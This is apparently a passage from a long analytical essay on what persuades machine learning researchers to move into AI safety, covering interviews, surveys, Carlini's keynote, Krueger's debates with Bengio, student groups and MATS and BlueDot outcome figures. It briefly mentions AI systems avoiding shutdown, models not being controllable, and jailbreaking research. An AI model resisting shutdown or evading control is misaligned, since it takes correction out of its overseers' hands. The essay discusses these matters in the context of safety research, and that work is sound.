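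It is hard to know how far the interviews caused even these changes. The researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. Between the interviews and the follow-up, companies also released several striking new systems, including DeepMind's Gato, which could play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm. A researcher who became more interested in AGI that summer because of Gato might have partly credited the interview. On the other hand, an hour with a stranger offers much less opportunity for persuasion than a long argument between colleagues, such as the one between David Krueger and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

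### Why agreement so often stops there

As a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, counting short chats and talks as well as long conversations. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) reported that the academics were more open to the concerns than expected, but that even those who agreed the problem was really big, and knew they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. In a later comment, after talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and civil society, Hobbhahn guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions.

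Hobbhahn's explanation is mostly about incentives. Academics have to publish, and a PhD student takes a risk by dropping a half-finished thesis for a field that reviewers may not respect. Many preferred to redescribe their existing topic so that it sounded more like safety, which Hobbhahn thought understandable. Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive. More of their status depended on their current field, but they had also seen earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing, so their scepticism wasn't necessarily self-serving. Hobbhahn had more success suggesting a nearby problem, such as interpretability to someone who already worked on neural networks. A better argument that AI is dangerous doesn't help a researcher who already accepts this but has no suitable project.

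Gates went on to found Arkose, a small non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding. Arkose announced that 78% said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback, so the people who said this made up about 41% of everyone who had a call. They also gave the feedback immediately after the call, before they had time to do much. *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* shows that Arkose had earlier asked callers how much they thought the call would change their involvement. Both questions measure intentions, and the case of Gates's thirteen interested researchers is a reason to be cautious about those. A reader of the closing announcement asked whether Arkose had tracked callers' later careers or publications,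 which would be more useful to know.

### Familiarity and concern

If colleagues change minds by explaining things, researchers who know more about safety ideas should be more concerned, and in Field's survey they were. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which looked at a larger 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, also found that researchers who had thought more about very capable AI rated its risks higher.

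Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and worry can't establish this, because the worry may have come first, and people who dismiss the subject are unlikely to read much about it. Friends could also pass on both the vocabulary and the worry.

The safety researchers in the sample, who numbered fewer than a dozen, could also produce a good part of the −0.23 correlation by themselves, even if learning the safety concepts had no effect on anybody. They knew the concepts better than the other groups did, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

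An experiment can avoid this problem, and Field included a small one. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The first passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained worries about alignment. The second was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and the third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and very different passages had similar effects.

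Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and most people don't revise their view of their own field that quickly.

Field compared people's opinions before and after, whereas Gates asked people whether they had been affected. Because of this difference, the two studies together don't establish that talking changes researchers' minds and reading doesn't. Some of Field's participants might have said yes to Gates's question too, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same researchers.

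### Whether it matters who is speaking

Gates thought that coming across as friendly, knowing the arguments fairly well and having a Stanford post had probably helped the interviews go well. Gates conducted all 97 interviews, so the data can't show how a less friendly or less credentialed interviewer would have done.

In a later pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns had 28 researchers who had published at major machine learning conferences rate introductions to AI safety by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The researchers rated a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest, and essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, lowest. They generally preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. They complained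 about philosophy and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

The researchers surveyed may have trusted Steinhardt as one of their own, or they may just have found Steinhardt's posts easier to agree with because the posts barely mention alignment or existential risk. A commenter suggested testing this by keeping the articles and swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be the money or the access to researchers to run the test. However, Gates's own talk was rated near the top, even though it is largely about existential risk and Gates is not an AI researcher. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had yet to pay them, which may have raised the rating, though they seemed willing to criticise. The study also measured approval rather than persuasion, and a researcher can like an essay without changing their work.

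### A keynote from a peer

In October 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling in Montreal. The conference drew more than a thousand researchers, according to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a set of reflections from CNTR, a technology-responsibility centre at Brown University. In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), a written version of the talk, Carlini said he wanted to convince people who were making language models more capable to work on safety instead.

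Carlini's talk avoided much of what researchers had complained about to Gates and Hobbhahn. Carlini started with harms that had already happened, including a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and discussed human extinction late in the talk. Carlini mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence will kill everyone, but told the audience to find grounded counterarguments rather than dismiss it as science fiction. Carlini left the choice of topic to the listeners, telling them to think about which risks their own skills suited, and admitted to not knowing how to do useful research on misalignment.

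Carlini appealed mainly to the audience's sense of responsibility. Two months earlier, after a similar keynote at a cryptography conference, a cryptographer had asked why people who did not create the problem should give up their mathematics to fix it, and Carlini had no great answer. Carlini told the Montreal audience that language-model researchers had no such excuse. By a rough count, about 80% of that year's conference papers were about making the models better, and 10% to 20% had something to do with safety, depending on how generously one defined it.

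Carlini could also offer a personal example. Two or three years earlier, almost all of Carlini's time had gone on established problems such as adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. By the time of the talk, about half went on risks that Carlini would once have called science fiction. Half is a little short of a switch, and the older security work already counts as safety on a broad definition. But a listener could see that a respected colleague had made the move without giving up a career. (Carlini also pointed out that an Anthropic employee stands to gain if language models succeed.)

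There is very little evidence of what the audience did next. An attendee writing for UMass Amherst's *Thoughts on COLM 2025* (2025) discussed the talk under a heading about rethinking safety, and said many ideas from the conference were still vivid a couple of months later. But that attendee had gone to Montreal to present a paper on jailbreaking, or getting models to ignore their safeguards, and the Brown researchers who wrote about the keynote belong to a centre that already studies the responsible use of technology. Carlini hoped to reach people who worked on raising benchmark scores, and they are much less likely to blog about a safety talk, whether or not it changed their minds.

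Carlini wanted a much higher share of papers at the following year's conference to be about risk. That share would be easy to measure, but a rise would be weak evidence that the keynote caused it, because safety was already becoming fashionable in universities and the share would probably have risen anyway. A better test would be to compare the later papers of people who heard the talk with those of similar researchers who missed it.

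## Advisors and students

A doctoral student works for several years under an advisor, a professor who supervises their research, and can't disagree and walk away as they could from a keynote speaker. The advisor may determine what the student works on without ever trying to change the student's mind about AI risk. Students also influence their advisors, though with much less power. In one of the better-documented arguments about AI risk between two machine learning researchers, the student was the one who was worried.

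### What an advisor controls

Advisors rarely have to forbid a topic, because students often drop an idea when the advisor looks doubtful. Most early ideas deserve some doubt, so the student may not be able to tell whether the advisor dislikes this particular idea or the whole subject. David Krueger experienced a mild version of this as an undergraduate in 2009, when a professor gave a five-minute talk on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Krueger thought it looked like exactly the right approach, but the professor ended with the conventional view that such networks didn't work. Krueger didn't return to them until late 2012.

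Advisors also suggest topics, sometimes without much thought. Samuel Bowman, who later became a professor at New York University (NYU) and moved into safety research, arrived at Stanford to study phonology, the sound systems of languages. A guest lecture on neural networks helped turn him towards computing. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023), Bowman told Potts, his former advisor, that he had wanted to test whether neural networks could recognise that one sentence follows from another, but had found the existing data sets far too small. Somebody in an advising meeting remarked that he could just build one, and Bowman took a couple of months to take the idea seriously. The plan was for 10,000 to 50,000 examples, but then Potts found a lead at Google and the money paid for about 500,000. The data set won an award and became a standard test in the field.

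None of this had to do with safety, but a student with a safety project also needs someone to say the idea is worth trying and someone to find the money. The story also shows that researchers may not remember who influenced them. Bowman thought the remark had come from either Potts or his other advisor, Chris Manning, and Potts couldn't say which either.

Money can also tie a student to a topic. Many doctoral students live on a paid research post in their advisor's lab, funded by a grant for a particular project. A student who stops working on the project may lose the income as well as the supervision. When the student later applies for jobs, employers will want a letter from the advisor, who has watched them work for years. A lukewarm letter greatly hurts the student's chances of being hired, and the student will probably never see it.

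An advisor who knows people in safety research can make the move much easier. When Bowman used an NYU website to announce a new safety group in 2022, he named the companies and labs he would recommend to job-seekers, told other researchers that Open Philanthropy might pay for similar work, and offered to advise them on getting funding. Students in his group could get such advice in person. Fellowship mentors can offer it too, but they usually work with someone for only a few months and don't decide whether that person gets a doctorate.

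An advisor who moves into safety can also set an example, as Carlini could for the keynote audience, but students may find it hard to follow. Yoshua Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that changing direction is easier for people who are already established. Students have no tenure or long publication record to fall back on.

Students choose where to apply and professors choose whom to admit, so an advisor and student who both work on safety may have already shared that interest when they met. Krueger's case is unusually informative because he chose his advisor for deep learning and then found that they disagreed about where it was heading.

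### A mailing list in Montreal

In 2007 a fellow undergraduate convinced Krueger that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history, though Krueger assumed it was at least a century off. In late 2012 he watched online lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun. The lectures brought his estimate down to a couple of decades. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he went to study under Bengio already concerned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but he found that nobody was really thinking about it.

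Krueger started his master's degree in 2013 and at first kept quiet. Then a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after AI became superhuman. He answered that it would probably eat the Earth, and that it was hard to predict anything after that. As he remembers it, everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and his attempt to explain didn't help.

The longer argument began after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in 2014, when newspapers were full of simplified versions of the book. By Krueger's account, Bengio attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction and went on Radio-Canada to play it down. He then posted the broadcast to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks.

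Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He quoted the letter's accompanying research agenda, which warned about AI systems avoiding shutdown, and he pointed out that nobody yet had a satisfactory design for a system that wouldn't. He considered a call for more research too weak and thought researchers should refocus on these problems. In his view, making people aware of the risk was worth some distortion in the press.

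The thread had 66 replies. Krueger wrote 21 of them, and Bengio wrote 11 even though he considered the subject science fiction. Other members of the group wrote the remaining 34, so Krueger was also arguing with, and in front of, young deep learning researchers, some of whom may have been easier to persuade than Bengio.

Bostrom's book put the subject on the agenda, and Bengio sent the first email. Krueger believes that AI researchers engaged with the arguments only because the publicity made them feel they had to defend themselves. But if nobody on the mailing list had disagreed with Bengio, as Krueger did, the email would probably have drawn a few approving replies and no debate.

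The two also argued in person. Krueger's most vivid memory is of Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. This is Krueger's account, and he may remember Bengio's weakest argument better than the others.

Krueger says that almost everyone he talked to about the risk in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. He told the parliamentary committee that extinction was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. But his own career survived, and an advisor can think a student is wrong about something this important and still let him continue his work. After his master's, Krueger stayed at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, for a doctorate under Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville, and he is now a professor there.

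### What Bengio says changed his mind

In *Research*, an outline of his work, Bengio dates the start of his move into safety to the beginning of 2023, about eight years after the email thread. He gave his reasons later that year in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

According to the essay, he had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood intellectually that an AI's behaviour might not match human intentions, but had not absorbed what this meant for his own career. He still thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy the benefits long before any danger. He also thought it would be hard to design safety measures for systems that would probably look nothing like the current ones. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but was content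 not to do so himself.

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than dismissive. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio also took this seriously because he had spent more than two years working on a training method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked, so he could see how somebody might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and about sometimes wishing he could brush these thoughts away.

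Bengio leaves Krueger out of this story and names him only at the end, among fifteen people he thanks without saying what each of them did. Authors usually thank people who commented on a draft, so the two were probably discussing the subject in 2023. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether the arguments of 2014 had any effect.

Bengio spoke about his former student at greater length in an interview that autumn, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said Krueger had been very concerned about these questions, but "I didn't really pay too much attention to this." Like many people in machine learning, he had thought the danger too distant to do anything about. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he might have answered that people would simply build AI to do what they want. Russell's book made him see that this was harder than it sounded. Once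 his timeline for AI also shortened, the conclusion seemed obvious to him.

Bengio's reasoning helps explain why Krueger failed to persuade him for so long. To be seriously worried, Bengio had to believe both that nobody knows how to control very capable AI and that somebody might build it soon. Krueger argued the first point, but in 2014 he had very little evidence to convince an expert that human-level AI was close, because the systems in their own lab were so weak. In 2023 Bengio could see how much AI had improved by typing questions into ChatGPT.

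On this reading, years of argument from a student were not enough to change Bengio's work, but they may have prepared him to change it within months once the evidence on timing arrived, because he had already heard the case about control. But Krueger wasn't his only source. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that by 2019 he had also read some of the safety literature besides Russell's book. If Krueger had gone to study in Switzerland, as he briefly considered, Bengio might well have turned to safety in the same year. It's also possible that without Krueger he would have dismissed Russell's book as easily as he had dismissed Bostrom's. Neither man has said anything that confirms this or rules it out.

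By 2026 Bengio was putting more weight on emotion in explaining why he changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had ignored the arguments about AI risk for years because he was working on making AI smarter, and people want to feel good about their work. He related his change of mind to a Buddhist idea that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion and that it takes another emotion, which in his case was love for his children. If he is right about himself, a better argument from Krueger in 2014 would have made little difference.

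Bengio gave this account three years after the event, so it may not be accurate. But he says in it that he had been avoiding an uncomfortable thought, which is presumably less flattering for a scientist than saying that the evidence changed his mind.

Colleagues did play a part once he had started to worry. He told 80,000 Hours that for a while he hoped somebody had a reassuring answer, so he talked to people who thought everything would be fine. They didn't convince him, and he came away understanding the arguments for concern better.

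Krueger, who as a student had once argued alone on a mailing list, later initiated the 2023 statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio, Krueger's former professor, both signed it. Bengio had already signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the statement can't have been what won him over.

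### Hinton and the same few months

TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes Hinton as Bengio's mentor and reports that Bengio began warning about AI in March 2023, weeks before Hinton left Google to do the same. Bengio told TIME that the two had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other," so the close timing may not mean that either followed the other.

If so, the most likely explanation is a common cause. Both men saw what the new language models could do and had the background to be surprised by it. They had also spent decades working on the same kind of neural network, so it isn't strange that they drew similar lessons. Each separately estimated that AI would outperform humans at every task in 5 to 20 years. Direct persuasion is unlikely if they didn't talk to each other, though each could have read about the other's views or heard of them from mutual friends.

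Hinton's reason, which he gave in a talk at Cambridge that May and which Bengio's essay summarises, was about hardware. People pass on what they know mainly by talking, at roughly 39 bits per second. Digital systems can calculate exactly and copy what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster, so many of them can learn in parallel and pool the results. An AI that worked on the same principles as a human mind would therefore end up well ahead of it. Krueger's emails had been about the goals a capable system might have, whereas Hinton's argument is about how soon such a system would overtake people, and it doesn't depend on anyone having persuaded him to worry about those goals. Bengio used the argument in his essay, so Hinton did influence his thinking, but only after Bengio had gone public.

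LeCun, the third winner of the award, saw the same systems and kept dismissing the warnings. So ChatGPT can't have been enough by itself to change minds, even among researchers with very similar careers. Having had a student like Krueger might explain why the three diverged, but with so few people, almost any other difference between them would fit too.

Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI rather than to take up technical safety research, so his departure also doesn't quite count as a switch. Bengio now does technical safety research, working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system he hopes to make honest by design.

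### A professor with effective altruist friends

Bowman turned to safety before ChatGPT came out, and was more open than Bengio about where he first encountered the ideas. In the announcement on the NYU website, he said that Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group that encourages people to donate, had inspired him to give to charities unrelated to AI. This put him in touch with effective altruists, who talked more than most people about the long-term course of technology, which "got some of these ideas on my radar".

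Bowman did not think that effective altruists were the reason he believed the ideas, and added that they have no special claim on them. His main argument came from his own field. Computers had reached human scores on most of the language benchmarks that researchers had considered credible in 2018 or 2019. Bowman had built several of those benchmarks, so he could judge this progress without relying on effective altruists. GPT-3 had also proved good at things nobody had designed it for. Another decade or so at this pace might produce human-like language use, reasoning and planning, in systems that nobody could properly inspect.

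This is a fairly clear example of independent reasoning about a borrowed idea. Bowman had a reason to play down the social part, though. He was trying to interest colleagues in language research, and he evidently expected suspicion, because the question he was answering included whether this was really about "Those Weird Rationalists" or colonising Mars. He also had other ties to the field by then, as he was on sabbatical at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy provided some of the new group's money. He discloses both in the announcement but doesn't say whether he was persuaded before he went to Anthropic or while he was there.

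Bowman's interest in alignment did not come from his old advisor, Potts, who asked him in February 2023 "what on earth AI alignment is". Bowman answered that building a capable system involves teaching it how the world and language work, and also getting across to it what you want, which is alignment. Potts replied that this was just what everybody in AI does every day, under a confusing name. He also thought the term implicitly raised the question of whose wishes the system should follow, such as those of rich or poor people, or of people alive now or in the future. Bowman said that researchers often leave this question to people who work on governance, but that he wasn't sure it could be separated so neatly from the technical work.

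By the end of his conversation with Bowman, Potts agreed that getting systems to do what people intend is hugely important, but he thought the whole field already shared that goal. He gave no sign of planning to change his own research. The conversation was friendly, the two had worked together for years, and Bowman was probably as well placed as anyone to explain the subject to him.

### What happened to their students

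When an advisor changes direction, students may follow because they agree, because funding has shifted, or because it is awkward not to. About a dozen researchers, including doctoral students, joined Bowman's group at the start. Its first projects were on questions such as whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it really does, and how people can supervise a system on tasks they can't do well themselves. Bowman warned in the NYU announcement that not everyone in the group would endorse everything he had written there, so some may have taken up safety projects without sharing their advisor's fears. Others may already have had the same interests and been waiting for a group to join.

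Bengio describes nearly the reverse. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his students seem to understand him and generally agree that AI is dangerous, but then think about their careers, their families and their need for a good salary. Ten or fifteen years ago, he said, people left his group for much lower pay and were less anxious about it. He suspects that enormous salaries have become a mark of status. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that safety work also pays well by any normal standard, and Bengio agreed, though it pays less than the alternatives.

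A less psychological explanation is that students now give up far more money by turning down an industry job than they did fifteen years ago, so the same amount of concern leads fewer of them to switch. Some of the agreement may also be politeness. These students are talking to the most cited computer scientist in the world, who may one day write their reference letters, and few would want to tell him that his new cause is mistaken.

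Bengio and Bowman have both stopped taking new students. Bengio wants to shrink a very large group so that he can concentrate on his safety project, for which he is looking for research scientists and engineers. Bowman led the NYU group until 2024 and now works at Anthropic, on long-term leave from the university. He continued to advise research at NYU during that leave. He has also offered to co-advise students who were interested in the risks and wanted to use methods outside his specialism, which takes a professor little effort and helps students whose main advisor knows nothing about safety. A professor's move into safety can therefore help students already in the lab but do little for those who would have applied the following year, and the field may lose an advisor if the professor leaves for a company.

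These remarks about their own students don't show how large an advisor's effect is. Someone could estimate it by classifying the papers students wrote before and after their advisors moved into safety, and comparing them with the papers of similar students whose advisors didn't move. Students who joined the lab before the move would be the most useful, because they can't have chosen the advisor for a concern the advisor didn't yet have. Researchers studying academic patenting have tried to separate advisors' influence from students' choice of advisor. Bengio's large group would be an obvious place to start a similar study of safety.

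### When the advisor disagrees

After reading *Superintelligence*, Alex Turner changed both research topic and supervisor as a second-year doctoral student. Turner's original advisor did not share Turner's concern about AI. Turner had to give up a paid research post on a project about molecules, with no promise of funding after the summer, and could not be sure that another professor would want a student who worked on AI safety. If none did, Turner might have had to abandon the doctorate or take on serious debt.

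Turner at first expected to study for years before being ready to work on safety, but a conversation with Anna Salamon brought the decision forward. Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops popular with rationalists, listened to Turner's plans for safety research during a taxi ride and asked why, given those plans, Turner was working on molecules. Salamon offered no new argument about AI. Turner had been avoiding the question and took another week to face it properly.

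Soon afterwards, the Center for Human-Compatible AI offered Turner an internship. Turner asked for advice from friends at Salamon's organisation, the university's confidential advice service and safety researchers around the world. Turner also read interviews with people who disagreed, and tried to imagine having made the move and regretting it a year later. Turner noticed that disagreeing with an expert is much harder face to face than in private, and harder still when being wrong will damage your career. Turner assumed that most students who disagree with an advisor in this way are mistaken and come to regret it.

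In the end the advisor argued against the move, and against alignment research in general, but didn't take it personally and accepted that the decision was Turner's. Turner found a new advisor and spent the summer at the center, working on Turner's own proposal for limiting the side effects of an AI's actions.

Turner's original advisor couldn't stop the switch, but made it difficult enough that Turner needed a lot of outside help to go through with it. Someone with the same convictions but no friends in the field might have finished the molecules project before switching. An advisor who knows less about AI may be easier to leave. A mathematics student making a similar move told Turner that the conversation with their advisors had probably been simpler, because the advisors knew nothing about AI and had no real opinion on whether its safety mattered.

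## Reading groups, courses, fellowships and workshops

Alex Turner could ask friends in AI safety for help when leaving an unsympathetic advisor. Most doctoral students have no such friends, and a number of organisations now exist largely to help them meet people in the field. These organisations run university reading groups, online courses, weekend retreats, research fellowships with a mentor, and workshops for established researchers. Many organisers say they hope to change people's careers. Yixiong Hao, a computer science student who co-directs Georgia Tech's safety group, told Georgia Tech that running it offered "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems" than anything Hao could do directly in the next few years.

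Most participants are students or recent graduates choosing a first research topic. Some machine learning researchers who already work on another topic also take part, but organisers rarely report on them separately.

### From a reading group to a job

Suppose Nadia, a second-year doctoral student in Boston, works on computer vision and knows nobody in AI safety. A friend she used to do problem sets with messages her to recommend an AI safety reading group.

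In the autumn of 2022, the organisers of student groups at Harvard and MIT asked well-connected students to recommend their introductory programme to friends, especially by direct message. They presented alignment as an interesting technical problem more than as a moral duty. In three months, a circle of about 15 students who read papers together grew into two organisations. More than 230 people applied for the programme, about 130 enrolled and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their review. MIT lost a larger share of its participants than Harvard. The organisers weren't sure why, but one guess was that fewer people at MIT had joined with friends.

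Nadia would mostly gain knowledge from the reading group. MIT AI Alignment now runs an eight-week course that takes two hours a week, requires no background in AI and provides free food. She would discuss trends in AI, the evidence for misalignment and various approaches to safety. She would also see the same few people every week, including a facilitator who might already do research in the area. In 2022, all but one of the Harvard and MIT facilitators had researched the topic of their group. Many participants that year liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after a lot of people had left.

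After an AI safety course, participants could go on a retreat, where they would make friends who share their interest and meet people who already work in the field. AISST, Harvard's AI safety student group, runs weekend workshops with MIT's group every semester, from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon. In 2022, two such retreats brought together 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants told the organisers that they had become much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field.

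A student from Carnegie Mellon University went to one of these weekends in late March 2026 and described it in *Are we cooked?*. On the flight there, the student wrote down some prior views, but later warned that they look more extreme than they were. The student distrusted AI companies, thought people had exaggerated the arms race between the US and China, and advised against dropping out of university, since the world wouldn't end in five years. On the first evening, a speaker from Anthropic had everyone list their probabilities that AI would kill more than a billion people in various scenarios. On the second day, the student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day thinking or talking to others.

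By the flight home, the student thought there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research very soon, and was less sure that working at OpenAI was wrong. The student still wanted to do a doctorate, despite some unexpected pushback about going into academia, and still favoured strict regulation. Much of the effect seems to have come from finding out that people in the field really held the views the student had seen online, and that many of them shared some of the student's doubts, which is difficult to learn from a reading list. Conformity may also explain some of the change, since the student had spent two days with people who mostly took the risk very seriously. But the student already belonged to a safety group and hoped to work on interpretability, so the weekend did more to change the student's views than to bring the student into the field.

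Nadia still doesn't know whether she is any good at safety research. To find out, she needs a mentored project, and MATS is the best-known place to get one. In summer 2026 MATS offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and housing and meals. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. A mentor can tell Nadia which of her ideas are worth pursuing and, after watching her work for months, can tell other people whether to hire her.

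That last service may matter most when she looks for a job. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on an endorsement from a colleague they trusted, and gave less weight to interviews and publications. They found ordinary academic references of little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A glowing letter from Nadia's computer vision advisor might help her less than a frank page from a known safety researcher. A fellowship can therefore make a student's career less dependent on her advisor.

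### Who joins, and who goes on

The student groups have grown, but their membership figures are hard to compare. In 2023 The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, counted 35 people in Harvard's group, AISST, and roughly 50 more in its fellowship. AISST has since put its membership at around 95, including students at the law and business schools. MIT AI Alignment advertises more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people on its Slack, but the university's club directory lists 127. The group admits people from elsewhere in Boston, who may be missing from the directory.

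None of these figures counts people who changed what they work on. Many members probably cared about the subject before they joined. In MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*, the group calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", and someone who isn't worried would be unlikely to sign up. (Coefficient Giving funds it.)

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has published more detail than most groups. In the 2025–26 academic year, it accepted about 126 people into its technical introductory course, only 15 of them PhD students. About half the technical participants had left by the end. More than 15 of the group's members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs, in what the group considered an outlier year.

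The organisers attribute much of their success to one-to-one meetings, and hold about four a week with newcomers. They think reading blogs and listening to speakers isn't enough to make someone give up their expected career. They say Hao had dinner with a newcomer called Parv and made Parv an organiser within about a week. Parv then did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. By contrast, of about 40 people who joined study groups with little personal contact, only two still work with the organisers.

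However, the organisers report that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, had expressed interest early on. This suggests that the group mostly speeds up people who were already inclined to move into the field. But the organisers may have strengthened this pattern themselves, because they deliberately spend their time on the keenest members, refer them to opportunities and tell them they have potential. Sceptical participants who might have come round after five dinners probably never attended that many.

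BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives the clearest figures on prior interest. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, admitted 342 people to the course and later looked up what each of them was doing, using LinkedIn, personal websites and a survey in January 2024. It judged that 18 had already worked on AI safety when they were admitted, and that 123 were doing so more or less full time at follow-up. These figures include people who did not answer the survey.

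Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is around £1,400 for each new safety worker if the course deserves credit for all 105, and £7,500 if it deserves credit for only the 20. Both are cheap, but the estimated effect differs by a factor of about five depending on whether the 85 are counted.

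Even the figure of 20 may be too high, because ChatGPT came out between the course and the count and might have led some of these people to turn to safety. BlueDot had no comparison group, and it doesn't report how many of the 342 were machine learning researchers who had been working on other topics.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS is much more selective. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out the weakest applications, a scoring system reduced the rest to about 600, and mentors then ranked the people who had applied to work with them. MATS places each cohort with about 100 mentors, so fellows can expect a fair amount of attention from them.

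Around the start of 2026, MATS reported that it had supported 446 fellows over four years, with more than 100 mentors from AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. About 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded a safety organisation. By June, MATS had supported more than 500 researchers, and MATS (2026) specified that the 80% covered only alumni who had graduated before 2025. Excluding later graduates is reasonable because some may still be on an extension, but it also omits those who have been looking for work while fellowships were producing far more graduates.

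The 80% share overstates how many people MATS brought into safety, because many would have found another way in. Applicants to an AI safety fellowship generally want to work on AI safety already, and the mentors pick the ones who look most likely to be good at it. Comparing applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one would give a better estimate of the program's effect.

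In early to mid 2024, the MATS fellowship surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied, and 78% of them said they were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently.

A response rate of 46% leaves a lot of room for error. It implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment and 85 didn't reply. If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the true share was 36%. If all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to fill in a form about it. (MATS said at the time that it was also tracing where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, which should give a better answer.)

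Eighty-two per cent of respondents called their peers either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the listed types of connection. One respondent found it hard to attribute the benefit to any one person, describing "an osmosis process" that included seminars, peers, other people's mentors and parties.

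The fellowship didn't suit everyone. One alumnus felt out of place in the safety community afterwards and lost some interest in the field. Another said that leaving for unrelated work had slightly harmed their relationship with their PhD supervisor. A third was working as a postdoc on other topics and thinking about alignment in their spare time, and may have tried to move into safety without managing it.

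MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 chose greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. MATS concluded in its commentary that connections and credentials dominate and that people name skills less often, even though skill is at the top of its list. Combining connections and references would put contacts first, with 45 mentions, but some alumni may have chosen both.

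Skill and contacts probably shouldn't be treated as alternatives, because fellows learn much of the skill from their mentors and peers, and someone who ticks "skill" may be thinking of a mentor. The 2024 respondents gave similar answers. Among those who had got past a first job interview, 49% credited MATS with improving their skills and 38% with giving them credentials an employer could recognise.

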